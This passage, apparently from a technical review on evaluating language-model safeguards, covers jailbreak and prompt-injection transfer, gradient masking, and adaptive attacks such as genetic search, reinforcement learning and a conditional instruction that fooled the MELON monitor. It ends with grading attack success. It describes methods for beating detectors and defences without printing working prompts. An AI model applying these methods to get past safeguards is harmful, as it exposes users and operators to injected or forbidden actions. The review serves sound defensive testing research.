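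Shared training data is the third possible explanation for transfer. Zou and colleagues thought some transfer might occur naturally between any models trained on similar text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested models that read both images and text, using gradients to build images that made a model comply with harmful requests. Among several models that had started from identical components and trained on overlapping data, an image built using one model raised the others' scores for answers that were both harmful and useful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model used to build the image scored about 87.5%.

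However, sharing training data was not enough for the attack to transfer well. The researchers built an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tried it on the same model after three passes. Most of the effect was gone, with a score of about 40% compared with about 30% without any attack, even though the later model had the same starting point and data.

### Where transfer works and where it fails

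Transfer between less closely related vision-language models failed almost completely. Schaeffer and colleagues built images to attack either one model or eight jointly, and in both cases the images broke every model they were built on but none of the others. However, an image built jointly on eight near-copies of the target worked almost as well as a direct attack.

Text suffixes transfer inconsistently between models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the 2023 procedure on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over that of the plain request. The average gain was zero on three of the models with the most thorough safety training. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

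Many of these suffixes barely worked even on the models they were built for, which may be why this result seems to contradict the finding that jailbreaks transfer well between similar models. Suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, so there was little to transfer. Angell and colleagues accounted for each jailbreak's strength on the source model, and their stock collection covered 33 strategies. The kind of attack may matter too. *Guiding not Forcing*, a 2025 paper on transfer, summarises earlier work as showing that hand-written and heuristic jailbreaks generally transfer better than gradient-based ones.

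Newer measurements fit that pattern. *AttnGCG* (2024) reports that GCG suffixes built on open models succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, while its own improved suffixes succeeded 1% of the time. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) shows that GCG can break GPT-OSS-20B directly, but describes transfer between models as still weak.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) built attack images on a 7-billion-parameter surrogate and tried them on frontier models. On GPT-5, the paper's method succeeded on 26% of requests, but 24% of the same requests succeeded with no attack. Without that baseline, 26% would have looked like moderately successful transfer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell from 30% without an attack to 20% with one. The paper attributes the weak transfer to the surrogate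 being at least ten times smaller than the targets.

Prompt injections written by people transfer between models much better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents built on 22 frontier models. The organisers then replayed successful attacks on the other models. One template, which only needs the harmful task filled in, worked on 45% to 58% of all tested behaviours for three Gemini models and on 33% for two models from other developers. Attacks that worked on one model tended to work on others from the same developer.

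*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and several model families. Participants could see what worked on one model and rework it for another, so part of this apparent transfer is adaptation. The organisers also published 95 attacks that broke Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but none of the closed ones. They selected these attacks for release, so the number can't be used to estimate what share of attacks fail to transfer.

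Transfer also depends on direction. In the 2025 competition, attacks that had beaten the most robust models were the most likely to work elsewhere. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which evolves made-up conversations that prepare a model to comply, found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, while attacks from weaker models did not necessarily work on stronger ones. It therefore recommends large open models as surrogates. But a robust surrogate is useful only if the attack succeeds against it. Meade and colleagues built suffixes on the most resistant models in their study and found no consistent transfer from those either.

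### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a stored list of attacks that testers replay unchanged. Someone developed each attack on an earlier model and kept it because it worked there, so replaying the list is a transfer attack with those earlier models as surrogates. Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers for testing new defences this way. They broke twelve defences, and the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

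A fresh set of stored attacks can still be a hard test. The organisers of the 2025 competition stored 4,700 of its attacks and ran them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. Skilled people had recently written these attacks for money. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models.

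A fixed test set loses value as developers patch or train against its attacks. The organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private, partly to stop developers fitting models to known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues withhold most of their attack strings and intend to refresh the benchmark through further competitions. They argue that security benchmarks go out of date even faster than capability benchmarks, because both attacks and defences keep changing.

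Comparing a new model with an old one on the same list of attacks can also mislead, if the list contains only attacks that beat the old one. Suppose the developer of the weapons filter collects 100 jailbreaks that broke version 1 and replays them on version 2, where 30 succeed. The fall from 100% to 30% greatly exaggerates the improvement, because a different model that was no more robust than version 1 might also have resisted many of those prompts. The same effect appeared on a larger scale in the 2025 competition, where attacks worked best on the models people had designed them for. A fairer list would draw equally on attacks developed against each version.

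Fixed sets remain useful for catching regressions. If 30 stored attacks work on version 2 and 55 work on version 3, the defences have probably got worse, and the developer can find this out within hours and at little cost. Rerunning the stored prompts also shows whether a vulnerability that was fixed has returned. An old prompt that works still counts fully against a claim of robustness, because a real attacker could send the same prompt.

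### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat gradient attacks without being robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as gradient masking, in which the attacker is left without useful derivatives. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but this search can't find them.

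Randomness can have a similar effect because each gradient reflects only one random draw. Very long computations can too, because their gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers fully broke six of those and partly broke the seventh.

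Their repair for the rounding case is simple. Let $g$ be the rounding step and $f$ the classifier. The attacker runs the full defence to get the model's answer, but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

This works because rounding changes the image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

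Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack that may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

All five signs suggest that the gradient search is missing attacks it should find. The black-box sign is the most useful here, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for it by running query-only attacks and attacks transferred from a model as similar to the target as possible. The same model without its defence is a good surrogate, since its gradients work normally. They also advise comparing results input by input, because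 averages can hide inputs that only the black-box attack broke.

Suppose a developer tests a defended model on 100 forbidden requests. A gradient search on the defended model succeeds on 5. Prompts prepared on the undefended version succeed on 40 when sent to the defended one, including 3 of the same 5. A white-box attacker could have sent those prompts too, so 5% understates the white-box success rate. The two attacks together succeeded on 42 requests, so the developer should report a rate of at least 42%. The developer should then study the 37 requests on which only the transferred prompts succeeded, and repair the gradient search, perhaps by starting it from those prompts. If the repaired search succeeds on 60 requests, the lower bound rises to at least 60%.

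A defence that shows none of the five warning signs may still not be robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied one such defence, which adds random noise inside an image network. In one of their tests, the noise raised accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the defence had actually made the network about 6 points less robust.

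For language models, a transferred attack that beats GCG is weaker evidence of masking, because GCG can get stuck even on models without a special defence. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied defences with the deliberately simple goal of stopping a model from writing the word "purple". Training the models against attacks made them harder to break with GCG, which needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-written starting point. Working suffixes still existed, and suffixes that transferred from elsewhere made good starting points for the search on Llama-2-chat. The person repairing the attack needs to know whether the cause is masking or a poor search, but the developer in the example above would have to withdraw the 5% figure either way.

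### When a transfer attack fails

Suppose the developer of the weapons filter sends it 200 prompts prepared on open surrogate models, and none succeeds. The filter may be strong, or the prompts may have been weak on the surrogates, fitted to them too closely, or prepared on models too small or too different from the target. Meade and colleagues say little about closed models because a company may have patched its model against a known suffix or put a filter in front of it, and an outsider cannot tell which of these stopped the attack.

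The developer can rule out some of these explanations by reporting how often the prompts worked on the surrogates and how often the plain requests worked on the target. It can also use surrogates much closer to the target than an outsider has, such as earlier checkpoints of the same model. If strong attacks developed on those also fail against the target, the result is stronger evidence, though Schaeffer and colleagues found with near-copies that even a little further training can stop an attack from transferring.

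A failed transfer test is, at best, evidence that the model resists an attacker who has similar surrogates, sends prepared prompts and gives up when they fail. An attacker can easily do better than that. When Zou and colleagues gave a team member 30 seconds to reword each request on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, nearly all of the requests then worked.

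## Adaptive attacks

The team member who spent 30 seconds rewording each failed request was carrying out a small adaptive attack. An attacker can also adapt before sending anything, by finding out how the safeguard works and building an attack around it. Researchers call both adaptive, but the difference matters when a test fails.

In one sense, an adaptive attack relies on knowledge of the defense's design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses "adaptive" for attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense". In another sense, an attack is adaptive when the attacker uses feedback, looking at the reply to each attempt and changing the next one.

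An attack can adjust to the model as it runs without being designed for the system it targets, and vice versa. GCG, run unchanged against a model with a filter, reacts to the model at every step but ignores the filter. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes an attack that was designed for its target but used no search. Anthropic's interface at the time let users write the opening words of the model's reply. The researchers studied how the product worked and found an attack that combined a compliant opening with a prompt template. It worked on all 50 of their test requests for every Claude model they tried, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

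### Why testers assume that attackers know the design

The weapons filter shows why designers should assume that attackers know how a system works, an assumption known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Employees know the filter's design, the developer may describe it in a paper, and training a new one takes time. If the filter works only while its design stays secret, one leak breaks it, and the developer may not notice the leak.

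Researchers who defended image classifiers were slow to test their defences against attacks designed for them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that had faced such an attack was close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such a test, and broke every one. Most added no robustness over an undefended model.

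Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Some of the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking what the new defence changed. For several of the defences, the testers had optimised the wrong quantity, much like a tester who runs GCG with its generic objective against a filter that screens the model's answers. A better optimiser would not help in these cases, because the objective itself is wrong.

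Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the gradient carries almost no useful information. Because this defence masks gradients by design, the researchers changed the search method. They also kept their attacks simpler than those in the original papers, since it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. They often needed to defeat only one or two components of a complicated defence.

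They concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### Early adaptive attacks on language models

Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the language models of 2023 and 2024. Their basic attack needed only a model's next-token probabilities, not its gradients. They wrote a prompt template with a list of rules for the reply and added a 25-token suffix. A random search then changed a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at a time and kept each change that made a compliant first word, such as "Sure", more likely. For difficult requests, they started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request, a method they call self-transfer.

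The template alone had a 0% success rate on Llama-2-Chat-7B. Adding random search raised the rate to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. The standard template also had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o, and random search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time, and the full attack reached 100%.

The clearest case was R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. In an earlier test, GCG had succeeded on 6% of requests. The standard template with random search and self-transfer did little better, at 12%. The researchers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular structure, a request followed by a strange suffix. They switched to a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer to imitate, and the success rate rose to 90% before any search. The same prompt worked less well on other models, including Llama-2-Chat.

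Developers have long since replaced these models, and current ones resist attacks much better. The success rates also come from only 50 requests, and GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded. Even so, a tester who had run only the standard attack would have reported R2D2 as one of the most robust models in the study.

### The four-step loop

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked language-model defences with general methods that a tester could adapt to each defence. Most of their automated attacks used reinforcement learning or genetic search. The table shows how each method carries out the four steps of their attack loop.

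| Step | Reinforcement learning | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | An attacking model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and its score, and tries again, for five rounds | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new prompts after reading a sample of earlier ones |
| Score | A formula that the researchers wrote for each defence | A critic model reads what the target did and gives a mark from 1 to 10 |
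| Select | The best of the five attempts becomes the score for that session | The pool keeps the best prompt of each type, sorted by length and diversity |
| Update | Training changes the attacking model's weights to favour what scored well | The new prompts and their marks enter the pool for the next sample |

Genetic search improves without changing the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model sees better examples each time, along with the target's responses to them. The critic's score matters because it shows which failed prompts came close to succeeding. With only a record of success or failure, the search would become random. For most of the detectors tested, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score.

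In reinforcement learning, the attacking model itself changes. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions for each test case and trained the model with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the sessions with one another. In its usual form, session $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{32})}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_{32})},$$

and training makes the prompts from sessions with a positive advantage more likely. If one session scores 1 and the other 31 score 0, the successful session has an advantage of about 5.6 and the rest have about −0.2. If all 32 score 0, there are no differences to learn from.

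A strong defence often produces this last case. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that could see only the target's outputs. With standard GRPO, the defence blocked nearly every prompt, and the attacker stopped trying varied prompts before it found one that worked. The team then changed the training to keep prompts varied and give rare successes more weight. The improved attacker showed that leading prompt-injection defences were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. So if a reinforcement-learning attack fails, the tester should check whether the attacker ever got a useful score.

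Nasr and colleagues reduced this problem by using scores that rise gradually, such as the probability the target assigns to a forbidden string. They also built knowledge of the design into their attack on Data Sentinel, a defence that depends on a secret key. They added a term to the score for how well the defence's second model could still repeat the key, and gave the attacking model the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence. The attacker did badly at first, found a few prompts that partly worked, and then improved quickly.

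A score that suits jailbreaks can be wrong for prompt injection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) points out that jailbreak methods usually reward a compliant opening, while an injection against an AI agent has to make the agent produce a correctly formed tool call.

These methods weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Claudini* describes its AI agents, which write new optimisers, as an automated form of adaptive attack. However, people still chose the score in both projects, which is much of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought required judgement. The search now needs little human help, but a tester still has to understand a defence well enough to define what counts as beating it.

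### Results by type of defence

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked fall into four groups. Defences in the first group change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's stored attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but genetic search raised the rates above 95%. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for the user's task, so repeating the task did not help. Reinforcement learning broke RPO, the third defence in this group, as the gradient attack had.

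The second group of defences trains the model on examples of attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench requests. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign reported that AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks using genetic search succeeded 96% of the time.

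Detectors make up the third group. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, genetic search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, and a detector that flagged them would also flag many legitimate messages.

The last group of defences, Data Sentinel and MELON (discussed below), relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The attacker had to pass this check and make the main model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

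These figures can't be used to rank the defences because the attacks had different goals. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen phrase, an attack on Circuit Breakers if the model gave harmful answers, and an attack on Spotlighting if an agent took a harmful action. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, and they warn against comparing results across defences.

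The AgentDojo results are easier to compare, because the search mostly faced the same 80 scenarios. All figures here are percentages.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stored attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Genetic search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Genetic search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
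| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |

The stored attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but genetic search broke the undefended model in three quarters of scenarios. A tester who relied on the stored attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence.

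The choice of base model also affects the most striking contrasts. The 1% rate for Spotlighting came from running it on Meta-SecAlign, which let through only 5% of stored attacks without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped against stored attacks, lowering their success rate from 30% to 28%.

Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This drop may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run and results vary a lot between runs, or a prompt may help a model that is already fairly resistant. They expect a search with a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not show this.

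PIGuard had a lower rate, 71%, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A detector that blocked every message would have a perfect security score, so the 71% means little without the task completion rate.

### What knowledge of the design adds

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with and without knowledge of its design, a rare comparison that helps measure how much this knowledge helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from instructions hidden in that material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

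With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, genetic search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON works. By chance, it found injections that took effect in the first run and not in the second. When the researchers gave the attacker full access to MELON's paper and code, the model writing the prompts soon produced a conditional instruction that told the agent to behave innocently if its task was to summarise. The success rate rose to 95%.

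Knowing the design thus eliminated about four fifths of the attacker's remaining failures. It also gave the attacker a method that should keep working, rather than a series of lucky finds. But the attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge, so secrecy would have protected MELON very little. A developer who tested only with an uninformed attacker would still have learned that the defence was weak, but would have underestimated how weak.

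Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, made a similar comparison using gradient attacks. They tested eight defences on two small agents, with six of the defences used on both. They had full access to the models, defences and prompts, and adapted an attack to each defence. Every attack succeeded more than half the time on 100 test cases from InjecAgent.

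For two of the defences, they also tried strings built with GCG against an undefended agent. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Defence | Agent's model | String built without regard to the defence | String fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24 | 76 |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22 | 61 |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53 | 79 |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 54 |

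The paraphrasing defence rewrites incoming text before the agent reads it, which normally breaks an attack string that depends on exact tokens. To get past it, the researchers first found a string that controlled the agent, then searched for a second string that made the paraphraser output the first. An attacker would build this only if they knew about the paraphraser. For the perplexity filter, the researchers switched to a gradient method that writes more natural text, so that comparison changes the algorithm as well as the aim.

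The study is limited because both agents used small models that are now old, few real attackers have access to every component, and the researchers tested each defence alone. A developer cannot tell from these results how much harder a combination of defences would be to beat. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

### What the target's replies add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studies the second kind of adaptation, using a benchmark in which one language model attacks another. Each of its 21 scenarios gives the defending model a job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker controls part of the input and tries to cause a specific forbidden result, such as an approval or a leaked password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and, after each one, sees the defender's reply and whether the attempt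 worked. The defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 945 contests. The table shows the percentage of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
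| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show the maximum.

The increase could come from having more attempts and not from learning. Over all contests, the attacker won 3 of 945 in the first round. If every later round had been an independent try with the same chance, the attacker would have won about

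$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{3}{945}\right)^{15} \approx 4.7\%$$

of contests by round 15, but it actually won 11.4%. Three wins are too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. On three scenarios, they gave every attacker 15 attempts but hid the history from half of them. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and those who could not won none.

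This is good evidence that memory matters, but the test doesn't show how it helps, because an attacker with no history can neither learn from the replies nor avoid repeating itself. The choice of attacker mattered too. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. Attacking models may also refuse to write some attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training for their reinforcement learning. A low success rate for an adaptive attacker may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak or unwilling.

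Attack success also depends on whether the defender remembers earlier rounds. In three scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, giving the defender this memory cut the success rate from 57% to 31%. Also changing the attacker's instructions to suit one continuous conversation cut it to 15%. Real attackers can usually avoid this memory by opening a new chat, so a developer should test with fresh sessions unless its product links a user's conversations.

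Jain, Hartmann and Li also added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. The attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios where the attacker invented an authority, but did not change in one where the attacker tried to extract another user's password. An attacker who had read the paragraph might have found a way around it, as happened with MELON.

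### Safeguards outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems, the agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't add a new action. This works only if the agent can plan the task in advance, so the design is poorly suited to tasks where the agent has to read an email to find out what to do next.

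*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these defences still need to be tested by an attacker who knows the rules they enforce. Its proposed attacker would optimise text against the monitor, forge the labels that record where data came from, and try to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. If the attacker's success rate stayed near zero, that would be evidence that these defences are much stronger than the ones Nasr and colleagues broke.

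*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model's prompt, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This defence suited the task because a developer knows its own secrets and can write code to look for them. No simple program can recognise every useful piece of weapons advice, so a weapons filter has to rely on a model.

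### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers far more computing than real attackers may have, but their genetic search needed few queries. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all combinations of model and defence. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. In the test of secret-keeping, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed every secret within 10 rounds. Reinforcement learning takes more computing, because the attacker has to train a model.

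Adaptive attacks also become easier as attacking models improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defenders resisted less as the attacking model got stronger, and that Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the paper's adaptive attacker broke 6 within 25 queries, while a ready-made attack broke 2. Since 6 is still a small number, a tight limit on queries may give a product some protection.

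The information these attackers need is a better reason to doubt that they are realistic. Few outsiders can see a detector's confidence score, and a hundred blocked questions about weapons from one account ought to attract attention. A developer that relies on these limits should state them in its threat model and rerun the attack with the scores hidden and the number of attempts capped. The limits are weaker for prompt injection, because attackers can often practise on their own copy of the agent, where the victim's provider may see nothing unusual.

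A second objection is that an attack fitted to one defence is weak evidence about the typical attacker, who has not read the paper and won't run a search. The evidence partly supports this. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, strings fitted to one defence usually worked best against that defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attack beat all four detectors. A 95% success rate from an informed search therefore poorly predicts how often ordinary misuse will succeed.

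However, the typical attacker can copy an attack that someone else has already fitted to the same product. Jain, Hartmann and Li saved 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed them without changes. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally broken, compared with 12% against the other two models. If one skilled person breaks the weapons filter and posts the prompt on a forum, every reader of that forum has an attack that already fits the filter.

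## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

It is easy to tell that an attack on an image classifier succeeded if the classifier labels a photograph of a cat "truck". Attacks on language models are harder to judge, because the models write free text and their developers usually forbid something as vague as "harmful" output. Rando and colleagues point out that no formula defines "harmful", so researchers have to judge the harm in each reply, and non-experts judge it poorly. A layperson who reads a set of bomb-making instructions can see that the model complied, but can't tell whether the design would work.

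### Four thresholds

Researchers use "success" for at least four different results:

1. The model did not refuse.
2. The reply contains on-topic content that answers the request.
3. The content is correct.
4. The content gives real help beyond what public sources offer.

Suppose a company sells mechanical puzzle boxes, and its support assistant must never explain how to open them. A tester finds a jailbreak and uses it to ask about ten boxes in one conversation. The assistant refuses twice. Three replies neither refuse nor help: one restates the question, one tells a story about a locksmith, and one praises the woodwork. The other five list steps for opening the box. The tester tries the steps on the real boxes, and two sets fail because the assistant invented a hidden magnet. The other three sets work, but fans posted the solutions to two of those boxes online years ago.

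| Threshold | Replies that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| On-topic content | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Correct content | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Help beyond public sources | 1 of 10 | 10% |

All four rates describe the same transcript. The higher thresholds also take more work to apply. A program can search for refusals, but the tester needed the boxes to check the third threshold and had to search the fan sites to check the fourth. For the weapons filter, checking either of these two thresholds would require a domain expert, meaning a specialist in the field of harm.

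Not every attack needs all four. A threatening letter, for example, does harm without being correct. A prompt injection against an agent usually succeeds when the agent takes a particular action, such as sending a file, and a program can check for that. But in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran for human red-teamers, the scoring software sometimes made mistakes, so people ruled on appeals.

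### Jailbreaks that yield useless answers

Many early jailbreak papers applied only the first threshold. One reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, with an example that seemed to show the beginning of bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the full replies they obtained contained nothing anyone could act on.

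Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model rate each reply for how specific and how convincing it is, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. A reply that is fully convincing but only moderately specific, at 0.5, scores 0.75.

To check their grading method, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 and took the median rating for each. Compared with these ratings, searching for refusal phrases overrated replies by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. The phrase search overrates replies partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which the search doesn't detect. Souly and colleagues also tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests. The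 jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

StrongREJECT rates whether an answer sounds right, which falls short of the third threshold. It also can't test the fourth, because its designers chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. That choice made replies easy to check and safe to publish, but a perfect score is no evidence that a model can help beyond what public sources offer.

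The choice of grader still changes results a great deal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the researchers graded replies by searching for refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a Qwen3 model graded them using StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of 50 replies that the researchers read, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

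Which grader is stricter can also depend on the attack. An attack that wraps requests in layers of science fiction scored 37% with the Qwen3 grader and zero with a trained classifier, but the classifier was much more lenient than Qwen3 on translation attacks. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so their results can't show which grader was right.

### How graders fail

Gao compared automated graders with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier that a gradient attack later fooled found 97% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small chat models that Gao instructed to act as graders rarely flagged harmless replies but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Adding a single refusal sentence before unchanged harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. It also misled a human annotator twice in a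 sample of 80.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This removes false alarms, but a grader that misses many successes needs a second correction for recall, the share of harmful replies that it finds:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

One of the chat models had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.174, so if it classified 10% of attacks as successful, the true success rate would be about 54%.

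Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. At that error rate, if only one reply in a hundred were harmful, the measured success rate would be about 17%. The error would usually be smaller, because plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than the harmless replies in Gao's sample. Even so, false alarms make up a larger share of reported successes when the safeguard is strong, so the tester needs human labels from the test itself.

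Attacks that make many attempts are more likely to produce false alarms. Best-of-N sends randomly altered versions of a request until a grader flags a reply. If the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce a "success" even if the model never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked five kinds of attack, including best-of-N, against 6,642 human labels. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before a correction for precision and the lowest after it.

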